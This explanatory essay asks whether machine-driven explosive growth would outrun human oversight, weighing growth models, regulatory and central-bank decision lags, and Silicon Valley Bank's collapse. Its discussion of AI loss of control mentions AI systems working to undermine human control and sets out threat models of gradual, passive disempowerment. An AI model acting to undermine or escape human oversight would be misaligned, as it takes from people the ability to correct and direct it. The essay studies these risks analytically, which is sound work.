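# Whether rapid economic growth after a singularity would leave people unable to keep pace with markets and decisions

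## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, predicted that organisations in an economy run mostly by machines would shorten their decision cycles and put "fast machine minds in key positions of authority", which would "marginalize slow bureaucratic human committees, regulators, and the like". The prediction takes up only a few lines of the article. Hanson used the term singularity to mean a break in the growth trend after which the economy grows many times faster, with world output doubling every week to every month instead of every 15 years or so. He thought this would happen once machines could do most of the mental work that people do. He expected that even a small part of the new wealth would let people live comfortably, and he did not present the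 change as a disaster.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that anyone who expects world output to double in weeks will find it hard to picture this without minds much faster than biological ones. He did not dwell on the point, since his case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not rest on growth curves. But Katja Grace took it up in her online *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), asking whether people could keep control of an economy that grew so fast, and how fast it could grow while they kept it. Nobody who replied offered a number. The sharpest reply was "What makes you think it's in control?", and its writer added that central planning had lost a lot of ground in the 1980s.

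That objection is fair, and answering it requires a definition of control. In her answer, Grace distinguished two ways of losing control. Unintended consequences can overwhelm everybody's plans, as already happens, or people's share of all the purposeful influence in the world can shrink until it hardly counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more exactly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can be in control without anyone steering the economy, as long as they can decide what they want from it, such as a reliable food supply, get it, and change their minds later. The paper adds that control comes in levels, so someone can lose control of the details while keeping control of what matters.

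The claim is that growth after a singularity would be so fast that people could no longer understand, direct or correct economic activity well enough to get what they want from it.

### Five premises

Hanson stated a forecast and gave little argument for it. An argument for the stronger claim needs five premises.

| Premise | Kind | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth: machines make the economy grow many times faster | Economic, resting on an assumption about AI (that machines can do most human work) | Some slow step, such as building power stations, holds back everything else |
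| Decisions: such growth needs decisions faster or more numerous than people can make | Institutional | Most decisions repeat, so people can settle them once with a rule |
| Competition: firms and states that stop waiting for people do better | Economic | Laws or customers punish those who drop human approval |
| Return: people who have left cannot step back in before harm is done | Institutional | People keep the skill, the information and the legal power to intervene |
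| Drift: results then move away from what people want | About AI, and about the firms that use it | Machines go on serving people well when nobody watches |

The conclusion holds only if five conditions are all met. Growth must be much faster than it is now, or committees will have the years they are used to. It must also bring many new kinds of decisions, because one rule may cover a million similar ones. Someone must gain by dropping human approval, or the economy will move no faster than people can approve decisions. People must be unable to step back in soon enough to repair what went wrong in their absence. Finally, the machines must stop doing what people want. Otherwise people, like passengers on an aircraft, can give up the work of deciding and still get the results they want.

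The growth and competition premises depend on each other more than the table suggests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of checking whether the machine did what someone wanted falls slowly, if at all, because checking takes human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. As long as firms wait for the check, the supply of human checkers limits the value the economy really produces. But a firm that skips the check gains privately, while much of the risk falls on others. Measured output can then explode while people's influence over it declines, an outcome Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy".

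A common reply to forecasts of explosive growth is that people would be the bottleneck (the slow step that limits the whole process). They would be if everyone kept waiting for them, so the reply assumes that the competition premise is false. However, the model is theoretical. It shows how the premises could fit together but doesn't measure how fast the gap is opening.

There is a little evidence for the return premise, and it is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had worked for several months with AI-assisted diagnosis became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. A loss of that size would not stop a doctor from taking over again. Catalini and colleagues worry about a slower loss of skill that is harder to undo. People learn to check expert work by doing junior work first, so a firm that automates its junior jobs also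 stops training the people who could later check expert work.

### Too fast, too many, too complicated

"Unable to keep pace" covers at least three different problems. One is that events can move too fast for people to react. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the slowness of human action could by itself cancel human control of a machine, even one less intelligent than its owner. His example was a driver whose car hits a wall before he can take in what he sees and stop.

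There can also be too many decisions for people to check, even if each one is easy to judge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an imaginary manufacturer whose software makes purchasing decisions every few seconds. While the managers are still reviewing the first batch, the software places hundreds more orders.

A decision can also be too complicated to understand, however much time people have. Someone may spend a month studying an insurance policy and still not know whether it covers a burst pipe. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) raises this worry about markets of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as buying or negotiating, with little human direction. Without suitable rules, these markets might be more complex than today's.

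The distinction matters because the three problems have different remedies and growth affects them differently. A delay would save the driver. Extra staff, or a check on a random sample of orders, would help the managers. The householder needs an explanation, which neither a delay nor more staff would provide. Faster growth leaves less time to react and probably means more decisions per day, but it does not in itself make any one decision harder to follow. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year can already be beyond anyone's full understanding, so complaints that nobody understands modern finance are weak evidence about what fast growth would do.

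Events can be "too fast" for people even when they unfold over months. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He is ruined because his decision lag, the time between a development and the response of the person responsible for it, is longer than the time the damage takes.

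### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in an automated process in terms of a loop. Chin and colleagues break the loop into sensing the situation, deciding what to do and intervening, repeated until the goal is reached. A person is in the loop if she approves each decision, on the loop if she watches and can step in, and out of the loop if she does neither. In the purchasing example, a manager in the loop signs every order. A manager on the loop lets the orders go out, but watches the totals and can press a button to stop them. A manager who has moved on to other work while the software keeps running is out of the loop.

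These labels describe the formal arrangement. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that a human in the loop is not enough if he is only a symbolic approver "without time, competence or authority". Milder problems can also occur. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, people working with an AI on an annotation task were in the loop and had the authority to correct its mistakes, but they were less likely to do so when a correction took extra effort.

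A person is on the loop only if she can notice a problem, decide what to do, and stop the process before the harm becomes irreversible. If software can spend a year's budget in ten minutes and the manager supervising it needs an hour to notice, she is out of the loop, even if she is still formally its supervisor. Faster software could therefore move people out of the loop across an economy without any announcement or change in their job descriptions.

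### No seizure of power required

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They observe that writing on "loss of control" usually refers to the better-known fear that a single AI system, or several acting together, will take power from people on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It calls loss of control active when AI systems work to undermine human control, and passive when people hand over important decisions that are then too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or when people trust the systems so much that they stop checking them.

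The claim about fast growth concerns a passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions without an AI seizing power. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early version, in which machines come to do most of the trading and consuming and no human decision-maker is responsible for the resulting economy. The "production web", a later scenario of automated companies that deal mainly with one another, is similar. Neither scenario requires a plot by AI systems, and switching off any one machine would not solve the problem. Every system might obey its owner, yet competition among the owners might still produce a result that none of them wanted. The two dangers are connected, since an AI that did want power could take it more easily from people who had already handed over most decisions.

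The same result could come about without fast growth. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's work and participation, and that this need weakens as machines replace people. Their argument uses the competition and drift premises and holds even if change is incremental. Showing that explosive growth is impossible would therefore refute the claim about pace but not their argument.

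Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that accounts like theirs include the social feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that counters it, such as political movements, organised resistance and open conflict. People who see their influence slipping would fight to keep it. This is a serious objection to the competition and return premises, but its force depends on speed, because resistance takes time to organise. A change spread over thirty years allows for much more of it than a change that takes one. Jedlička partly answers this by arguing that the expectation of advanced AI, as well as AI itself, may cause some of the most consequential disruptions. Those caused by expectation could begin before the economy speeds up. His historical cases illustrate the pattern but, as he says, do not show that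 AI will follow it.

### An answer taken for granted

The pace of change is thus close to the centre of the dispute, and writers on AI risk often just assume an answer. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, is unusual mainly in stating his assumption openly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how several harms from AI, such as disinformation and growing inequality, might compound into a catastrophe. Bales lists "a human-comprehensible pace of change" among the things he assumes "without argument". He assumes that AI will speed up social and technological change and that people's failure to adapt will do harm, but that they will still be able to engage with events, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. He contrasts this with radical change over weeks, days or even hours.

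Bales can reasonably assume a pace that people can follow, since he says his study is conditional. But he is assuming an answer to Grace's question, and the assumption does not hold throughout his article. In what he calls systemic control loss, competition leads the most powerful groups to hand most decisions to AI, and he gives several reasons why people might fail to intervene. Those who profit have little reason to act, and any group that steps back alone loses ground to its rivals. People may also have lost their skills, and the AI systems may decide too quickly for them to follow. This is consistent, because he meant his assumptions to describe the starting point and allows later developments to break them. But he does not say how fast decisions would have to be before people could hardly follow them.

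Hanson assumed the opposite in a few lines. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, because Bales is writing about the coming decades and Hanson about an economy that doubles within a month. If there is a speed of growth at which people can no longer keep up, it lies somewhere between those two, and neither author tries to estimate it.

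## How fast could an economy run by machines grow?

Hanson based his doubling time of a week to a month on economic history, not on a study of what machines can do. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he divided human history into eras of steady growth. For about 2 million years people lived by hunting and gathering, and their numbers doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. After industry arrived, world output doubled about every 15 years. By his count, farming had made growth about 250 times faster and industry another 60 times, so he reasoned that if one more transition followed the same pattern, growth would again speed up by a factor of 60 to 250.

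Hanson's arithmetic is off. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. To double every week, the economy would have to grow nearly 800 times faster than it does now, about three times the larger of his two jumps. Fifteen years is also a short estimate of the current doubling time. *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. World output doubled in the 15 years to 1975, then in the 20 years to 1995, and has taken longer to double since. With 20 years as the base, Hanson's ratios give doubling times of four months and about one month.

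Even the corrected range rests on only two ratios, one of which relies on guesses about how many people (or "protohumans") were alive 2 million years ago. Two cases can't show how much such jumps vary, or whether there will be another. The successive doublings listed in *Hyperbolic growth* took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40, which looks more like a gradual speeding-up than a series of jumps, and the speeding-up stopped around 1975. Hanson himself was cautious at first, writing in the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) that the pattern "weakly" suggested a new era with a doubling time in days. History does show that growth rates can change by large factors, but estimating the size of the next change requires a mechanism.

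### Workers that factories can make

Economists trace output to capital (machines, buildings and other things made for use in production), labour and ideas. People can add to capital by saving part of what they produce, but they can't add to labour in the same way, because a worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Once every machinist has a lathe, extra lathes add less and less to output, so long-run growth in output per head has to come from ideas, which people also produce.

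Hanson once doubted that any single invention could greatly speed up economic growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he pointed out that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised workers, distribution and regulatory approval, and that a huge improvement in one of them does little for total output. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers delivery. To have a large effect, an invention would have to improve nearly every kind of capital at once. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, he named a candidate, machines that could do what workers do. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such machines would affect almost everything.

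If machines replace workers, people can invest in every input, since a factory can make both the lathe and the machinist. Suppose that each unit of capital, now including machine workers, produces *a* units of output a year. People reinvest a share *s* of that output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out. Capital then grows each year by what people reinvest minus what wears out, which gives

growth rate = *s* × *a* − *d*

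Output grows at the same rate, and the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate. Hanson used essentially this equation in 1998. When an economy depends on human workers, *a* falls as capital accumulates because there are too few people to use it, but *a* can stay constant when the workers are machines.

We assume that capital is worth three years of output, roughly as in the United States today, so *a* is one third, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

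| Share of output reinvested | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1/3 | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 11.7% | 6 years |
| 80% | 1/3 | 21.7% | 3 years |
| 80% | 1 | 75% | 11 months |

The top row uses roughly today's saving rate. Most of the acceleration in the next two rows comes from reinvesting more, which makes sense only when new machines no longer need people to run them. The last row also requires capital to be three times as productive. For output to double every month with 80 percent reinvested, *a* would have to be about 10, which means that all the machines, buildings and power stations together would have to produce their own value in new goods every five weeks.

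Construction time slows growth further. If a factory takes a year to build, the factories opening today were paid for out of last year's much smaller output. With a one-year delay in the same example, capital that could otherwise double every month doubles about every five months.

New ideas, by contrast, can speed growth up. Machine workers do research as well as production, so a larger economy produces more ideas, and those ideas raise the output of every machine. But new ideas also get harder to find. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a condition under which growth still accelerates. The best estimate it cites, for the US economy, is that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. Growth then accelerates as long as a 1 percent increase in all physical inputs raises output by more than 0.68 percent.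 That condition is easy to meet, because a copy of the whole economy should produce about as much as the original, so 1 percent more inputs should yield about 1 percent more output.

With those numbers, every doubling of the machine stock raises productivity by about a quarter, so the next doubling takes only four-fifths as long. A doubling time of three years would shrink to one year after five doublings, which would take about ten years. If this continued, output would become infinite 15 years from the start. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

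The feedback from ideas is one of three drivers of explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu identified. The second is that the number of machine workers could grow very fast even without new ideas. By their estimate, enough computing hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year. The third driver is a one-off jump in output as machines take over many tasks within a few years, which could produce explosive growth for a while even if the growth rate later fell.

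The calculation about machine workers is weaker than it looks. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which the paper treats as possible, the economy would have to save everything it produced, although hardware prices have been falling. The $15,000 also excludes robot bodies. The paper's equations also allow plentiful workers to make up for scarce equipment. When investment is split to maximize growth, each machine worker has about $6,000 worth of equipment, compared with more than $400,000 per American worker based on the paper's figures for the capital stock and workforce. Machines might be able to produce with so little, but no one has shown this for steelmaking or power generation.

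### Robots, factories and power stations

One way to avoid that assumption is to keep today's production methods. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, did this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, could also operate robots. He then calculated the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together if they made their own machine workers and reinvested their output.

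He found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. These doubling times are much shorter than the three years in the table above, probably because his economy makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. Much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which don't help to build anything.

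Binder's figures are for physical output. He chose not to convert them to GDP because an economy like this would disrupt the prices used to calculate it. If output of steel and robots doubled every year while their prices halved, spending on them would not grow. So the number of factories could double every year without doubling people's income or the value of everything they buy.

Growth also wouldn't reach the yearly rate as soon as AGI arrived, because the factories that make robots don't exist yet and machine tools for building them are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Hanson's monthly doubling gets only weak support from Binder's calculation that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in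 six weeks. That calculation leaves out the building, materials and power the robot needs, and wages would be unlikely to stay at $30 an hour once there were millions of robots.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), for the research organisation Forethought. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, molecule-sized machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources.

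The two estimates of about a year support each other to some extent, though both assume that machines can do every job in industry. Going from a year to weeks is much more speculative. It relies on analogies with living things and on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as people make more of a product. Some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, but that isn't evidence that anyone could build a machine that copies itself as quickly and also makes steel.

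### How much one slow task can hold back

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the main argument against such rapid growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make most things cheap, the work people still have to do makes up a growing share of costs, and further progress in the cheap things matters less. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls these slow parts "weak links". For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

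The argument has an exact form. Let *f* be the share of tasks that machines can't do cheaply. Suppose they do all the others in unlimited amounts and people move to the tasks that are left. Let *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At *σ* = 0 it can't do so at all, and the argument applies for any value below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out this case, and their result amounts to

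output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−*σ*))

If people still have to do a tenth of all tasks and *σ* is 0.5, output can rise at most 100-fold. If they have to do a quarter and *σ* is one third, it can rise at most eightfold.

So unlimited machine labour can raise output only by a limited amount, as the sceptics say, but the formula doesn't limit how fast output rises. A 100-fold rise allows almost 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year. Spread over 80 years, it means just under 6 percent a year and a doubling time of 12 years. Binder makes the same point with the least flexible case, *σ* = 0. If people must handle one task in twenty, production can still grow 20-fold before it runs short of people, and by then, he thinks, machines will probably be able to do that task too. The sceptics' argument depends on the last tasks staying unautomated for decades, and Binder gives no evidence that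 machines will take them over sooner.

The last tasks to be automated also affect the timing. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines took over tasks at a steady rate, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, because each remaining task holds back everything else. Both sides would therefore expect slow growth in the early years of automation, so observing it would do little to show who is right.

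One of the remaining tasks could be making decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if AI systems are unreliable, people might have to keep the key decision-making roles, and their decisions would then limit growth. They judged this unlikely to prevent explosive growth but did not rule it out. If firms had to reserve a tenth of all work for human judgement, output could still multiply many times under the formula before those people became the limit. Competitive pressure to drop them would therefore come late, when the economy had already grown enormously and each human decision was delaying far more production.

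Land, energy and construction time might also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a 40 percent chance that a new limit would appear before growth accelerated tenfold, based on how rarely new limits had appeared as growth sped up in the past. They lowered that estimate after looking at particular resources. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up, and by their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. Output could therefore grow about 100-fold without using these resources more efficiently. As for construction time, China has grown about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in single years. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, but with AI to help achieve it.

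These limits also give a rough idea of how short doubling times could get. If the first doubling takes Binder's one year, and feedback from ideas makes each doubling take four-fifths as long as the one before, the doubling time falls to just under three months by the time the machine stock has grown 100-fold. Reaching one month would take more than 2,000 times the original stock, which at today's efficiency would use more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Better technology would raise the limits, but construction delays would slow growth well before it reached them. Hanson's three months is therefore about the shortest doubling time that known resources allow, and his one week is far too short for them unless machines become quite unlike today's.

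### Signs of acceleration so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that cheaper computing can set off such growth only if computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If people respond to falling prices by spending a smaller share of their income on computing, its rapid progress adds less to overall growth each year. A takeoff should also raise productivity growth and the share of income going to owners of capital. Capital's share had risen somewhat, but productivity growth had not sped up. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

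Nordhaus's data predate today's AI systems. His tests also work best if the economy approaches a singularity gradually. If the acceleration comes mainly from automating the last tasks, most of the tests would keep failing until shortly before it began. Still, the productivity test is the right one to keep running, and it has not yet turned lastingly positive. Jones points out that US growth per head has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity and computers. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that even this steady rate overstates the record. They find that, across many countries and periods, productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by a constant percentage, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. But they studied economies in which people did the work, and the case for explosive growth depends on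 that changing.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, placed the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is about AI systems that improve themselves, but much of it also applies to economic output. He argued that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He added that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. The growth models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, which is included in the figure of 0.32. But they do not resolve his general objection that such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence than a model carried far beyond the conditions in which it has been tested. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same reason for not being confident in their own conclusion.

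Software development is so far the best place to observe a bottleneck, because AI has changed it more than almost any other job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Those who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

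Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more code hardly makes up for a lack of review. If the whole economy worked like this, and people still had to do a tenth of all tasks, the ceiling in the formula above would drop from 100-fold to about 22-fold. It is doubtful that the whole economy would work like this, since the estimate comes from software alone and they warn against applying it to other fields.

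A release isn't a perfect measure of output either, because one release can contain ten new features or none. But usage data support the same conclusion. In the four app marketplaces the study covers, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, even though developers published more of them. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease some of these bottlenecks. If so, the 30 percent figure applies to the tools of the past few years, and better tools could raise it.

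AI research might speed up before the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when better AI would speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. It roughly estimates that this would happen if each extra point on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

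Even if AI research did take off, the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI programs run more efficiently, from the broad ones that raise economic output. Machines could become very good at narrow tasks while slow data collection holds back progress on broad ones. A takeoff in AI research would bring machines that can do most work sooner, but factories would still have to be built.

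Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. Both forecasts can be right, because the executives were thinking about tools they will buy in the next few years, while the economists were thinking about machines that can replace nearly all workers.

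### From ten years to a few months

The plausible growth rate depends mostly on how much work machines can take over. If people remain essential to most of it, there is little reason to expect output to double much faster than it does now, every 20 to 35 years. If machines do most work but a tenth or a quarter still needs people, the bottleneck formula allows output to rise eightfold to 100-fold. Over two or three decades, that means doubling every three to ten years. If machines can do practically everything, including building more machines, physical output could double every one to three years after a slower start. After several such doublings, the doubling time might fall to a few months. Doubling in weeks would require technology that nobody has built, and Hanson's historical pattern is too weak as evidence to make up for that.

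## How fast would growth have to be to outrun human decisions?

An economy that doubled every two years would be growing about ten times as fast as today's. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

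If people had also thought and negotiated ten times as fast, the same history would have happened sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, because AI can speed up research while people still need as long as before to read, argue and learn, and many political institutions keep to fixed schedules. So they offer a second version, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

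The second version is the better guide. The negotiations in 1962 were between two human governments, which would have negotiated at human speed however fast technology was changing. With faster technology, the Kennedys would more plausibly still have had their 13 days, but there would have been ten times as many crises per decade, and weapons would have changed during each one as much as they normally change in four months.

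But ten committees can study ten inventions at the same time, which the picture of short waking days leaves out by treating humanity as one person. If machines did most of the work, more people would also be free to sit on committees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill says he can imagine people becoming managers who spot-check the work of AI, with ten or a hundred times as many people in political decision-making, though he doesn't expect this to happen. His host suggests that Congress could sit around the clock, then adds that getting agreement to do so would probably take too long. MacAskill also expects firms to hand work to AI sooner than governments, which have to deal with data privacy, procurement rules and the question of whether a machine may legitimately hold political power.

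Adding people lets a society make more decisions, but it does little to shorten a decision whose steps must happen in order. Whether growth would outrun people therefore depends first on how long their decisions take now.

### From a quarter of a second to fourteen years

Economic growth can't outrun human reaction time. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and even if output doubled every month, it would grow by less than one ten-millionth in that time. Slow reactions matter when a single event is very fast, as in automated trading, but such events can happen at any rate of growth. Growth could outrun only the slower decisions that institutions make.

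Governments first have to find out what the economy is doing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of GDP 30 days after each quarter ends, which it believes is faster than any other country. Because the estimate covers three months, the activity it measures took place about 75 days earlier on average. Revised estimates follow after 60 and 90 days. BEA (2026) calculates that between 2000 and 2024 the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from the first estimate to the third. Better data, such as tax records, can take years to arrive. The delay can also grow without warning, as it did after the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when BEA (2025) cancelled the first estimate for the third quarter and published the figure on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended.

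The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, schedules eight meetings a year, about one every six and a half weeks. *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (Gerlach, 2026) notes that Indonesia's central bank decides monthly and Switzerland's quarterly. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the Fed), announced in October 2026 that one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 would deal only with long-term strategy, leaving fewer for rate decisions. The forecaster Omair Sharif, whom Reuters quotes in The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* (2026), expects this to leave 12 weeks between possible rate changes in late 2027.

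A central bank can act faster than any of these intervals. According to Mint's *The Fed's plan for fewer policy meetings could bring more market whiplash* (2026), the chair or any three members can call a meeting at any time, and the Fed has made six emergency rate cuts in the past 36 years.

Regulations take much longer, though estimates differ. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found an economically significant US rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the official agenda. At the Environmental Protection Agency it takes almost four. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the 16 rules it looked at took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

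The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes that such delays are typical across the government, giving a median of 13 months and attributing the long cases to particular agencies. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, typically needs just over a year, while the workplace safety agency averaged a decade on the four rules it completed. The Cato figure includes some rules that agencies issued almost at once, whereas Public Citizen counted only rules with large economic effects. Two and a half years is a reasonable estimate for an economically important rule that someone opposes.

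Legislators can act quickly in an emergency. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a plan to spend $700 billion on rescuing banks. The House of Representatives voted it down on 29 September but passed a revised version on 3 October, and the president signed it that day, 13 days after the Treasury sent its plan. The Dodd-Frank Act, meant to prevent another such crisis, became law in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and agencies then had to write the rules to carry it out.

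### Silicon Valley Bank

In the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023, people made some decisions within days and failed to make others for years. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described the events in his Senate testimony, *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023). On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on securities it had sold and would raise new capital. On Thursday, its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That was $4.2 billion an hour for ten hours, according to Axios' *The largest bank run in history* (2023).

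Customers withdrew a quarter of all deposits in one day and arranged to withdraw another 62 percent on Friday, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). Regulators normally wait until the end of the working day to close a bank, but they closed this one before noon, PBS's *Bank runs used to be slow* reports. On Sunday the government guaranteed all the deposits.

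The rescue came four days after the bank's announcement, partly because Congress had already given regulators the legal power to act. Only a small group had to agree. The boards of the Fed and the deposit insurer recommended the step, and the Treasury secretary approved it after consulting the president (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023). One decision covered every depositor, and the bank was shut, so no more money could leave while they deliberated. Without those preparations, regulators would have needed a new law, as in 2008, and the bank would have had almost nothing left by the second day.

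The run on SVB was far faster than earlier ones. Axios reports that Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over 10 days in 2008. Michael Hsu, a US bank regulator quoted by GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, put the figure at $19 billion over 16 days. By either count, SVB lost deposits at least 25 times as fast.

The St. Louis Fed's comparison suggests that smartphones and online banking saved depositors only hours or a day or two. Companies could already move money electronically in 1984, when Continental Illinois lost 30 percent of its funding in ten days. SVB's customers were unusual because they knew each other. Many had the same investors, who advised them to withdraw their money, and they coordinated by phone and on social media. By acting together, they withdrew money faster than regulators could respond, even though the economy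 was growing at an ordinary rate.

SVB's supervisors had been too slow for years before that. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, doubling about every 15 months. An economy of machines might expand at close to that pace, so SVB is a small test of human oversight at such speeds, and the results were poor. As the bank grew, it moved into a stricter category and got a new team of supervisors, who needed time to make their first assessments. Stress tests check whether a bank could survive a bad year. Barr told the Senate that SVB would not have faced one until 2024, three years after it crossed the size threshold.

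The supervisors were also slow to act on problems they knew about. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* (2023), examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They issued a formal finding in November 2022 and planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. The Fed itself concluded that its supervision was "too deliberative".

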